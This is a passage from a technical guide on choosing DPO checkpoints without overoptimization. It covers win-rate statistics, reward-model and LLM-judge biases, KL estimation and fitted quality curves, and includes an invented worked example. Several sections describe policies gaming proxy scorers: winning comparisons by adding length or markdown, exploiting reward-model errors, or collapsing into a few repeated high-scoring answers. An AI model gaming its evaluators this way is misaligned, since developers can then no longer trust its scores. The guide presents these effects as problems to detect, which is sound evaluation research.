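With 500 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points either way. A measured win rate of 53% is therefore compatible with no improvement. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 2,400 comparisons, since 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401.

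If two checkpoints are each compared with the baseline on a different set of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is 3.2 percentage points. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces this error, because an unusually hard prompt affects both checkpoints.

Mistakes by the judge make real differences look smaller. If a judge picks the response that people prefer with probability $a$, and its mistakes favor neither side, a true win rate of $w$ appears as

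$$0.5 + (2a-1)(w-0.5)$$

If the judge picks the better response 70% of the time ($a = 0.7$), a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%. Distinguishing 54% from 50% takes about 600 comparisons, whereas a perfect judge would need about 90 to distinguish 60% from 50%. More comparisons can make up for random mistakes, but not for a judge that consistently favors one side.

### An independent explicit reward model

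The simplest outside measure is the average score that an explicit reward model gives to a checkpoint's answers. The reward model should be trained on different preference data than the DPO run. Its scores have no natural zero, so the developer subtracts the average score of the reference model's answers, as Gao and colleagues did.

Scoring this way takes little enough compute to do for every checkpoint. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with two reward models in about 700 GPU-hours, or roughly 18,000 answers per GPU-hour. Their policy had only 1.4 billion parameters, and a larger one would be slower.

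An explicit reward model can also supply the training labels, as the gold model of Gao and colleagues did. This 6-billion-parameter model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the response it scored higher was always marked as preferred. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues repeated the set-up with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

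Neither group used DPO, but a developer could use the same procedure to rehearse a DPO run. The gold model labels the pairs, DPO trains on them, and the gold model then scores fresh samples from each checkpoint. Because the same model deliberately provides both the labels and the scores, its scores define quality in the experiment, and a fall in them can't come from a disagreement between judge and annotators about what a good answer is. The rehearsal can show that a particular beta and number of epochs cause overoptimization, but not whether people would like the answers from the real run.

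### What reward-model benchmarks predict

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. In its 2024 study Preference Proxy Evaluations, LMArena tested whether benchmark scores for reward models predict human preference after training. As *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes, nine reward models each picked preferred answers from the same 128,000 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LMArena used the picks to train nine copies of that model with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

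Among the metrics on human preference data, a reward model's accuracy best predicted how people rated the policy it helped train. Accuracy in the reward model's weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. However, people rated four of the nine trained models no higher than the starting model.

LMArena suggests that accuracy may suit a scorer used to label training pairs, while Spearman correlation may suit one used to rank checkpoints. The correlation measures how closely a scorer's ranking of whole models matches people's ranking. The two measures can disagree widely, as these results on difficult prompts show.

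| Scorer | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with people's ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The third scorer is a baseline that, judging by its name, looks only at length. It beats the Skywork model on single pairs but is far worse at ranking models. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels out random errors but not a consistent bias toward long answers. The 20 models in this test probably differed much more than neighboring checkpoints of one run, so we can't assume that a scorer with a correlation of 0.95 here would be as accurate on checkpoints.

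In more recent work, benchmarks predicted how well a reward model performs much better for some uses than for others. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from one fixed policy, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the picks. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, but some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies because the reward models came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts.

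Best-of-16 sampling stays close to what the policy already writes, so the 0.87 figure is most relevant early in a run. The mismatch problem arose when the reward model supplied the training signal, so it is not a reason to choose a judge related to the policy. Related models are also more likely to share errors.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different policies. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example with two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B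 collapsed.

Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' reasons. On the pairs that RRM-32B got right, its reasoning failed to match a reference explanation 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a kind reply to an upset user, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of kindness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them, so its own mismatch rate of 2% to 6% is probably too low. Reading a few dozen of a judge's explanations is an easy way to look for the same fault.

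Predicting results is even harder when preferences vary between people. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. All the published correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the ranking covered six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.37 from chance.

### Reward models are proxies too

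An explicit reward model is also a proxy, and its accuracy also drops on unfamiliar responses. Huang, Xia and colleagues argue in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data the reward model learned from. They keep the reward model up to date by giving it the policy's hidden states and retraining part of it on the responses it scored highest and lowest. This improved their reinforcement learning runs, but a scorer that depends on the policy's internal state and learns from its own rankings is no longer an outside check.

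Errors in the outside reward model matter less when it is used for evaluation than when it is used for training. In reinforcement learning, the policy is rewarded for finding responses that the reward model overrates. DPO doesn't train on the outside model's scores, so it doesn't directly push the policy toward those responses. The main danger is an error that the training labels share. If annotators favor long answers and the reward model also scores them too highly, the score can rise because answers are getting longer. Picking the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints also favors those whose scores are too high by chance, though this effect is much weaker than that of optimizing the score over thousands of training steps.

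A developer can test for such weaknesses directly with the method from Zang and colleagues' audit. The developer rewrites pairs with known preferences in the style of a late checkpoint and checks whether the reward model's confidence in the right answer falls. Comparing each pair with its own rewrite removes the variation between pairs. The developer then randomly flips the signs of the individual changes many times and counts how often an equally large average fall appears, to see whether the original fall could be due to chance. With enough pairs, even a trivial fall is statistically significant, so Zang and colleagues also require the fall to reach a minimum size set by the user.

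Ensembles of reward models provide another kind of warning of overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models give one response scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all give another response 1.2. The first response has the higher average, 1.4 to 1.2, because of a single outlier. The second scores higher on the minimum, 1.2 to 0.9, and on the average minus half the variance, 1.2 to 1.08.

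Best-of-n sampling showed no overoptimization when it used the minimum or the variance penalty as the score, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. It did overoptimize with the plain average when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Growing disagreement within the ensemble is a sign that the policy is producing text the reward models can't score reliably. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because five models trained on the same labels can all learn the same mistake. Two reward models trained on different data sources are therefore a better check than five seeds of one model. The ensemble also requires fine-tuning five models and doing five times as much scoring at each evaluation.

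### Language models as judges

A prompted language model can compare the policy's answer with the baseline's without any training. It can follow a rubric or other instructions about what matters, and give reasons that a person can check. But its judgments are also affected by features of the answers that have little to do with quality.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured judges' biases toward length and markdown formatting on pairs with the same content in different forms, where a fair judge would declare a tie. A score of +1 means the judge always preferred the longer or markdown-formatted version, and −1 means it always preferred the other one.

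| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Two people shown 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A DPO policy could therefore win more comparisons just by adding headings and lists. Removing the formatting from both answers before judging prevents this, but it also hides formatting that helps. To control for length, a developer can use a length-corrected win rate or compare only answers of similar length. The five judges are all older than the current models, so a developer should repeat the test on the judge they plan to use.

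The evidence on position bias looks contradictory. Soumik found almost none, with scores of 0.04 or less. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge each pair in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for Gemma 2. Indecision alone can't produce rates this high, because if a judge picks a given response with probability $q$ in each order independently, the winner changes with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 50%.

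The results may conflict because Soumik used pairs of identical responses, where "tie" is the obvious verdict, while Awuni and colleagues used different responses, often of similar quality. The second test is closer to comparing checkpoints, so skipping the correction would be unwise. The standard correction is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and discards information. If 55.4% of 500 pairs end in a tie for this reason, only 223 give a winner.

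Judges also favor text from related models. Awuni and colleagues found that models got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from the other judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges gave their own family's text about twice the probability per token. When the policy competes against its own reference model, both belong to the same family, so much of this advantage should cancel. It might not cancel completely, since a policy that has moved far from the reference model may write text that is less familiar to a related judge.

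A stronger model isn't necessarily a fairer judge. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Capable models often favored their own answers as much as weaker ones did, or more. Having judges compare the answers separately on each aspect of quality, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

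A judge can also favor models trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used those three models as judges. Their leakage score takes the win rate a judge gives its own student and the win rate another judge gives that student, and measures how far the first is above the average of the two, as a percentage of that average. If the judge gives its student 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% for one student model and 27.9% for the other. Between GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero.

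These student models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the numbers may differ for DPO. The problem still applies to DPO in principle, because an AI model often writes the responses or labels the preference pairs. For example, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so a GPT model is a poor judge of a policy trained on it. Li and colleagues found that leakage is hard for judges to detect and is worst on subjective questions.

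A good judging procedure can matter more than the choice of model. Soumik asked the judge models to reason step by step and score five criteria before choosing, and showed them each pair in both orders. On 400 comparisons with human labels, agreement with people rose by 7.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%, and by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%. The difference between those two final rates is within sampling error. At Soumik's prices, 2,400 comparisons would cost about $2.40 with Flash and $36 with Claude.

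If the judge gives each answer a score instead of comparing two, its random variation needs checking as well. The developers of *Thomson* have the judge score the same answers several times. Let $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{single}}$ be the variance between different answers to a prompt when the judge scores each once, and $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{repeat}}$ the variance when it scores the same answer repeatedly. They compute

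$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{single}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{repeat}}} - 1$$

If the two variances are 0.05 and 0.04, the result is 0.25, so real differences between answers make up only a fifth of the spread. The developers use this measure to reject noisy judges, then ask experts whether the remaining ones score the right things, because a consistent judge can still be wrong.

### Human comparisons

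If the goal is answers that people prefer, people have to decide when automatic measures give conflicting results. They can also notice faults that no one thought to put in a rubric. Annotators should see each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and be able to declare a tie.

People disagree with each other, though. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two annotators, who agreed on 266 of 400 pairs (66.5%). With three possible verdicts, chance would have produced about 35% agreement. Frontier models in the *R-Align* tests matched individual human votes 63% to 70% of the time, so part of their apparent error comes from disagreement among the voters.

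As LMArena points out, people can also prefer a wrong answer. This is more likely on subjects they don't know well, so for specialized work, a smaller number of comparisons by experts is more useful than a large number by volunteers.

Cost limits the number of human comparisons. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two language models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. If a human comparison cost as much as a human rating, 2,400 comparisons would cost $6,000 to $9,000. A few hundred are enough to check whether a cheaper judge agrees with people on this policy's outputs. The sample should include answers from late checkpoints, since a judge that agreed with people about the reference model's answers may misjudge later ones.

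### Tasks with checkable answers

Software can score some tasks without a judge. It can run a program against tests, compare a math answer with the known one, or check whether a reply obeys an instruction such as a word limit. Flattering prose doesn't affect the results, and the checks take little compute beyond generating the answers. Hidden tests and problems that are not in the training data keep the policy from passing by memorization.

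They also allow a sensitive comparison, because each problem serves as its own control. Suppose two checkpoints attempt the same 500 problems, and the later one fails 30 that the earlier one solved and solves 15 that the earlier one failed. Its success rate is 3 points lower. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{30+15-(30-15)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points, so the fall is probably real. On separate sets of 500 problems, the standard error could have been as high as 3.2 points, and the same fall would have been lost in the noise.

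To check for a loss of variety, the *Thomson* developers used reward@k, the expected best reward among $k$ answers to a prompt. From $n$ sampled answers with rewards sorted from lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to highest, $r_{(n)}$, the estimate is

$$\text{reward@}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, r_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ answers in which answer $i$ is the best. If a policy's four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, its reward@1 is 0.50 and its reward@2 is 0.68. A policy that always gives the same answer, with a reward of 0.55, scores 0.55 on both. Its reward@1 is higher, but it can no longer produce the 0.9 answer.

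In *Thomson*, accuracy and margin rose during DPO, and the DPO checkpoint also beat the starting model on a separate test. The test covered summaries, varied user queries, citation quality in research reports and questions about the model's identity. The developers did not use its prompts for DPO or to choose the DPO data mixture.

The training and test prompts were strictly separate, but the scorers may have overlapped. The project's rewards combined automatic checks with language-model judges, and a factuality judge had chosen some of the DPO pairs. Any test that reused that judge would partly measure how well the policy had learned the judge's preferences.

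Checkable tasks are a poor measure of tone, tact or clarity of explanation. A policy could keep solving every math problem while its advice to an upset user got worse. Checkable tasks work best as a check on correctness alongside a measure of open-ended quality.

### Behavior that the pairs did not target

DPO can also damage behavior that neither the preference pairs nor the main quality measure covers. For example, the safety-trained models began complying with unsafe requests, and counting refusals on held-out requests revealed this. Such a test also needs harmless requests, because otherwise a policy that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

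To look for lost skills, the developer runs a fixed set of tests on the reference model before training and again on later checkpoints, using the system prompt planned for deployment. After the first DPO stage, the *Thomson* developers found relative gains of 9.1% in multilingual tasks and 5.1% in reasoning, but also losses of 2.9% in coding and 3.3% in writing that an overall average would have hidden.

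These tests find only the damage someone thought to look for, and running many of them produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance threshold, a policy that hasn't changed has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Repeating a failed test on new prompts usually distinguishes a real loss from a false alarm.

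## Running the check and choosing a checkpoint

An outside measure scores one checkpoint at a time. To detect overoptimization, a developer needs scores for a series of checkpoints and an estimate of how far each one has moved from the reference model. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that don't appear in the training pairs, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for confirming the choice.
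2. Train at three or more values of beta.
3. Save checkpoints throughout each run, including several in the first quarter of the first epoch.
4. Sample a response to each prompt in the first group from every checkpoint and from the reference model.
5. Estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from the log-ratios of its own samples, with a standard error.
6. Score the same samples with an outside measure.
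7. Plot the score against the square root of the KL divergence and look for a peak.
8. Test the best checkpoints again on the second group of prompts, with a different measure.

Rafailov and colleagues produced their curves in much this way, using 256 held-out prompts. They could see a trend with so few prompts because they had dozens of runs. A developer with one or two runs needs more prompts to tell neighboring checkpoints apart.

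### Varying beta and saving early

The point of training at several betas is to get policies at different distances from the reference model. One might expect the smallest beta to give the largest distance, but Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it can do the opposite. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, so a smaller beta also makes the early updates smaller. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when this size falls to some value $\tau$, which depends on the learning rate, the noise in the gradients and the length of the run. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

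$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the derivative is too small from the start and the policy barely moves. The final $\Delta$ is largest when beta is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks for larger betas.

When Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent, the policy stayed close to the reference model at the smallest betas. The final KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at a beta of 0.002, but only 0.54 at 0.01. These betas are far below the usual 0.1, and most DPO runs use adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the updates and hide part of the effect. At ordinary settings a larger beta usually keeps the policy closer, but measuring the distance is safer than inferring it from beta. The loss can't replace this measurement, because Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL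 divergences differed several-fold.

Checkpoints should be closer together early in the run, for example at 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the first epoch. Many of the loosely constrained runs in the summarization experiments were best at 25%, so saving only at the end of each epoch would have missed the peak. If the first saved checkpoint scores highest, the true peak may be earlier still, and the run is worth repeating with earlier saves.

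### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it sums over every possible response. The usual estimate is the average log-ratio over $M$ responses sampled from the policy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_m\mid x_m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_m\mid x_m)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

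Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the log-ratios. If 256 responses have an average log-ratio of 8 nats and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 0.63 nats. The square root of the estimate is 2.83, with a standard error of about 0.63 / (2 × 2.83) = 0.11.

The responses must come from the policy's own distribution, which requires sampling at a temperature of 1, so that the token probabilities are unchanged, and not discarding unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives a different average. If the deployed model will use other settings, the developer needs a second set of responses for scoring. Cutting off a response leaves out whatever its later tokens would have contributed, so the length limit should be the same for every checkpoint.

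Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative although the true value never is. Negative estimates are most likely early in training, when the two models are close and the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL divergence. At a true KL of 0.2 nats, 16 samples would give a standard error of 0.16 nats, and about one estimate in ten would be negative.

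Many RLHF libraries use a correction by John Schulman that adds $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$ to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero and makes every sample's contribution non-negative. But it can be very large when the policy produces a response to which the reference model assigns a much higher probability than the policy does. A single response with a log-ratio of −10 contributes about 22,000, which would raise the average of 256 samples by 86 nats. Amini and colleagues show that the variance of this estimator can be unbounded.

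They propose a better estimator of the KL divergence, based on Rao-Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique. At each position in a sampled response, both models give a probability to every possible next token, so the estimator can compute the exact KL divergence between the two distributions. It adds up these values within each response and averages the totals across responses.

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at some position, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The ordinary estimate is +0.18 if the policy draws the first token and −0.22 if it draws the second. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.020 in both cases, which is the average of those two values weighted by the policy's probabilities. Both estimates are right on average, but the Rao-Blackwellized one is never negative and never has a higher variance than the ordinary one. It needs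 no extra passes through the models, because they already compute these distributions when scoring the response.

Some software reports KL per token instead of per response. At 0.83 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 166 nats, so a plot should not mix the two units.

### The curve and its peak

Plotting quality against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ makes the early part of the curve roughly straight, so the later bend is easier to recognize. This is because, for a small change to the policy, the gain in quality is roughly proportional to the size of the change, while the KL divergence is proportional to its square.

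Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also works as a summary of DPO results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain over the reference model, so it is zero at $d = 0$. If the measure is a win rate against the reference model, $R$ is the win rate minus 50%. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

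At the peak, the gain is $b\,d$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, and the gain there is 1.36. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is always $e$ times the value of $d$ at the peak. Under this formula, the policy has therefore lost its whole gain when its KL is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the KL at the peak.

The peak's location depends exponentially on $a/b$, so small errors in the fit can change it a lot. If $b$ were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the peak would be at 11.5 nats instead of 7.4. The fit therefore needs checkpoints on both sides of the peak, and a developer shouldn't use it to predict a peak that the run hasn't reached.

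Rafailov and colleagues fitted this formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other. Fitting both curves shows roughly how much the estimated peak depends on the choice of curve.

### A worked run

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains for one epoch at a beta of 0.1 and saves six checkpoints. The margin, accuracy, loss and chosen log-ratio come from held-out preference pairs. The KL and win rate come from the policy's answers to 500 separate prompts, and a judge compares those answers with the reference model's to determine the win rate.

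| Checkpoint | Share of epoch | Margin | Reward accuracy | Held-out loss | Chosen log-ratio (nats) | KL (nats) | √KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 58% | 0.68 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 57.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.15 | 63% | 0.65 | +0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 62.4% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.40 | 67% | 0.60 | −0.8 | 6 | 2.45 | 64.2% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.75 | 71% | 0.57 | −4 | 14 | 3.74 | 61.6% |
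| 5 | 75% | 1.10 | 72% | 0.59 | −9 | 26 | 5.10 | 60.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 1.40 | 71% | 0.66 | −15 | 40 | 6.32 | 54.6% |

The choice of checkpoint depends on the selection rule:

| Selection rule | Checkpoint | Win rate there |
|---|---|---|
| Highest margin | 6 | 54.6% |
| Highest reward accuracy | 5 | 60.0% |
| Lowest held-out loss | 4 | 61.6% |
| Highest chosen log-ratio, or last positive one | 2 | 62.4% |
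| Highest win rate | 3 | 64.2% |

KL rises throughout, so it doesn't select a checkpoint. The order of the other rules comes from the invented numbers, so it isn't evidence that the chosen log-ratio generally works better than the loss.

A developer who tested only the final model would see it beat the reference model 54.6% of the time and might call the run a modest success. But the policy had been almost 10 points better at an earlier checkpoint. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, the difference between checkpoints 3 and 6 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

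The exact position of the peak is less certain. A least-squares fit of $d(a - b\log d)$ to the gains, in percentage points, gives $a = 9.96$ and $b = 4.99$, which puts the peak at $d = 2.71$, or 7.3 nats. A quadratic in $d$ puts it at $d = 3.37$, or 11.4 nats. Both curves pass within 3 points of every measured win rate, and the measurements have a standard error of about 2 points, so we can conclude only that the peak is probably between checkpoints 3 and 4.

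The developer then compares checkpoints 3, 4 and 6 with the reference model on 1,000 fresh prompts, using a judge from a different model family. The win rates are 61.8%, 60.5% and 53.9%. The win rate again falls sharply by the end of the run, which confirms the overoptimization. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are still too close to separate. Checkpoint 3 is the better choice because it has moved less from the reference model and so has had less opportunity for unmeasured damage.

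Checkpoint 3's win rate is lower in the second test than in the first, which is common after selecting the highest of several noisy scores. If six checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the highest score would be 2.8 points above the true win rate on average. The second test avoids this bias unless the developer also uses it to choose among many checkpoints.

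A second measure can also help explain a gain. After DPO, Tang's tool-calling agent scored higher on both retail and airline tasks. The share of tasks with every action correct rose from 41% to 46% in retail but stayed at 46% in airline. Tang infers that the agent's overall strategy improved on airline tasks, but its individual calls did not become more accurate.

### What different combinations suggest

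The logged numbers are more useful alongside outside measurements. In the table, a "clear" change is at least two standard errors.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Margin up, win rate flat | The policy separates the dataset's pairs more widely, but its answers have stopped improving | Moderate; a small test can miss a real gain |
| KL up, clear fall in win rate with two independent measures | Overoptimization | High |
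| KL up, win rate down with one judge and up with another | A biased judge, or a trade-off between two kinds of quality | Low until people read the answers |
| Chosen log-ratio down, refusals of unsafe requests down | Harmful likelihood displacement | High that safety is worse; moderate about the cause |
| Chosen log-ratio down, win rate and task scores up | Harmless displacement so far | Moderate; a skill outside the tests may be worse |
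| Win rate up, answers much longer, scores on checkable tasks down | The judge may be rewarding length or style | Moderate; repeat with length control |
| Held-out loss up, reward accuracy flat | Overconfidence on the held-out pairs | High about the pairs; low about the answers |
| Average score up, scores for repeated answers to one prompt suddenly less varied | The policy may be repeating a few high-scoring answers | Moderate; read the answers |
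| Margin and KL both near zero after warm-up | Updates too small, or a fault in the trainer | High |

The row about less varied scores comes from Cha and Cho's reinforcement learning runs. The mean and standard deviation of the reward rose together at first. Later the standard deviation fell sharply while the mean kept rising, and the model then began repeating the same few sentences. Cha and Cho kept a checkpoint from before the standard deviation fell. The same check should work on a DPO policy if the scores come from an outside measure.

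### An earlier checkpoint, a larger beta or new pairs

The easiest remedy is to keep the checkpoint at the peak, which the developer has already saved and tested. Some developers prefer to train again and stop at that step, so that the learning rate decays fully by the end of the run. This produces a different policy, which needs its own test.

Another option is to retrain with a larger beta, but this doesn't always help. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) trained a model with DPO to choose software tools for questions about genomics, using betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At all seven saved checkpoints, the policy had almost stopped using tools. Its accuracy was between 38.97% and 39.33%, within 0.4 points of answering without tools, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning reached 45.46%. If the training favors a bad behavior, a larger beta may only slow how fast the policy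 moves towards it.

Training on new pairs of the policy's own responses, as in iterative and online DPO, addresses the cause more directly but requires repeated sampling and labelling. If the policy has started to produce a bad response that the original dataset didn't cover, the new pairs can include that response, and training on them can lower its probability.

A policy can't learn a behavior from its own fresh samples if it never produces that behavior. Cha and Cho showed this in a toy setup where each behavior is a cluster of points on a plane and one cluster is the target. A reference model with six clusters produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as a compressed version with three. After DPO on fresh samples, the compressed models had lower rewards and varied more between seeds. If good answers are rare in the policy's samples, the developer should add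 some from another source.

### Pessimistic methods

A pessimistic method assumes that a response is worse than estimated when the data say little about it. PEPO, the method Barla and colleagues developed, does this with an ensemble of policies. It splits the preference dataset into $L$ separate parts and trains one LoRA adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The modification adds a small constant to the margin, so each policy settles for a smaller margin than it would under ordinary DPO. PEPO then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives a response. Leaving out a correction that depends on the prompt, the result is

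$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x) \propto \min_{\ell}\, \pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

The table shows an invented case with three policies and three responses.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Policy 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Policy 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lowest probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After rescaling to sum to 1 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

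Policy 2 strongly favors response B, perhaps because of a quirk in its part of the data. The other two don't, so B ends up with a low probability. The method relies on the policies making different mistakes, which is why each one trains on different pairs. It would not correct a mistake that runs through the whole dataset.

One can sample exactly from the combined distribution by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. In the example, this accepts 65% of draws. With full-length responses, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued, and one evaluation took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU. For their main experiments, Barla and colleagues instead approximated the combined distribution by taking the minimum at every token, which doesn't require rejecting any responses.

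The table compares PEPO with two other pessimistic methods, giving each method's AlpacaEval win rate against the starting model at its best epoch, with standard errors. Chi-squared preference optimization adds a penalty that grows much faster than KL when the policy makes a response far more probable than the reference model does. The other adds an SFT term to the DPO loss.

| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with SFT term |
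|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off when the ensemble had enough policies, whereas ordinary DPO's dropped. Two policies were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Adding more made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy had less data to learn from.

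These gains are promising, but the evidence is limited. The standard errors cover only variation between prompts, not between training runs. The main comparison used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of other models, so the guarantees for the two rival methods don't hold there. Barla and colleagues expect a smaller gap when the reference model writes the responses. PEPO's guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, in which the policy can adjust each probability separately.

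The ensemble is faster to train but takes more compute to run. Each policy is trained on only part of the data, so with four GPUs in parallel, an epoch for Llama took 0.90 hours instead of 3.61. The adapters share one base model, so they need little extra memory. But every generated token requires a pass through each policy, and the ensemble is not a single set of weights that a later training stage could start from. PEPO also still needs outside tests, since Barla and colleagues used win rates to find the best epoch and the right number of policies.

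### The cost of testing every checkpoint

Sampling from every checkpoint and judging the results takes a tolerable amount of time for a model of moderate size answering single prompts. Barla and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on one GH200 GPU to generate and judge answers to 805 prompts from an 8-billion-parameter model. Six such tests would take three hours, a little less than one epoch of ordinary training in their setup. Testing five checkpoints at each of seven betas would take 17.5 hours, which is harder to justify for a routine run.

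Agents that work through many steps take more resources to test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with search tools, allowing up to 128 rounds per question. Their supervised fine-tuning runs lasted 1,396 training steps, but they had the resources to test only four checkpoints of each main variant.

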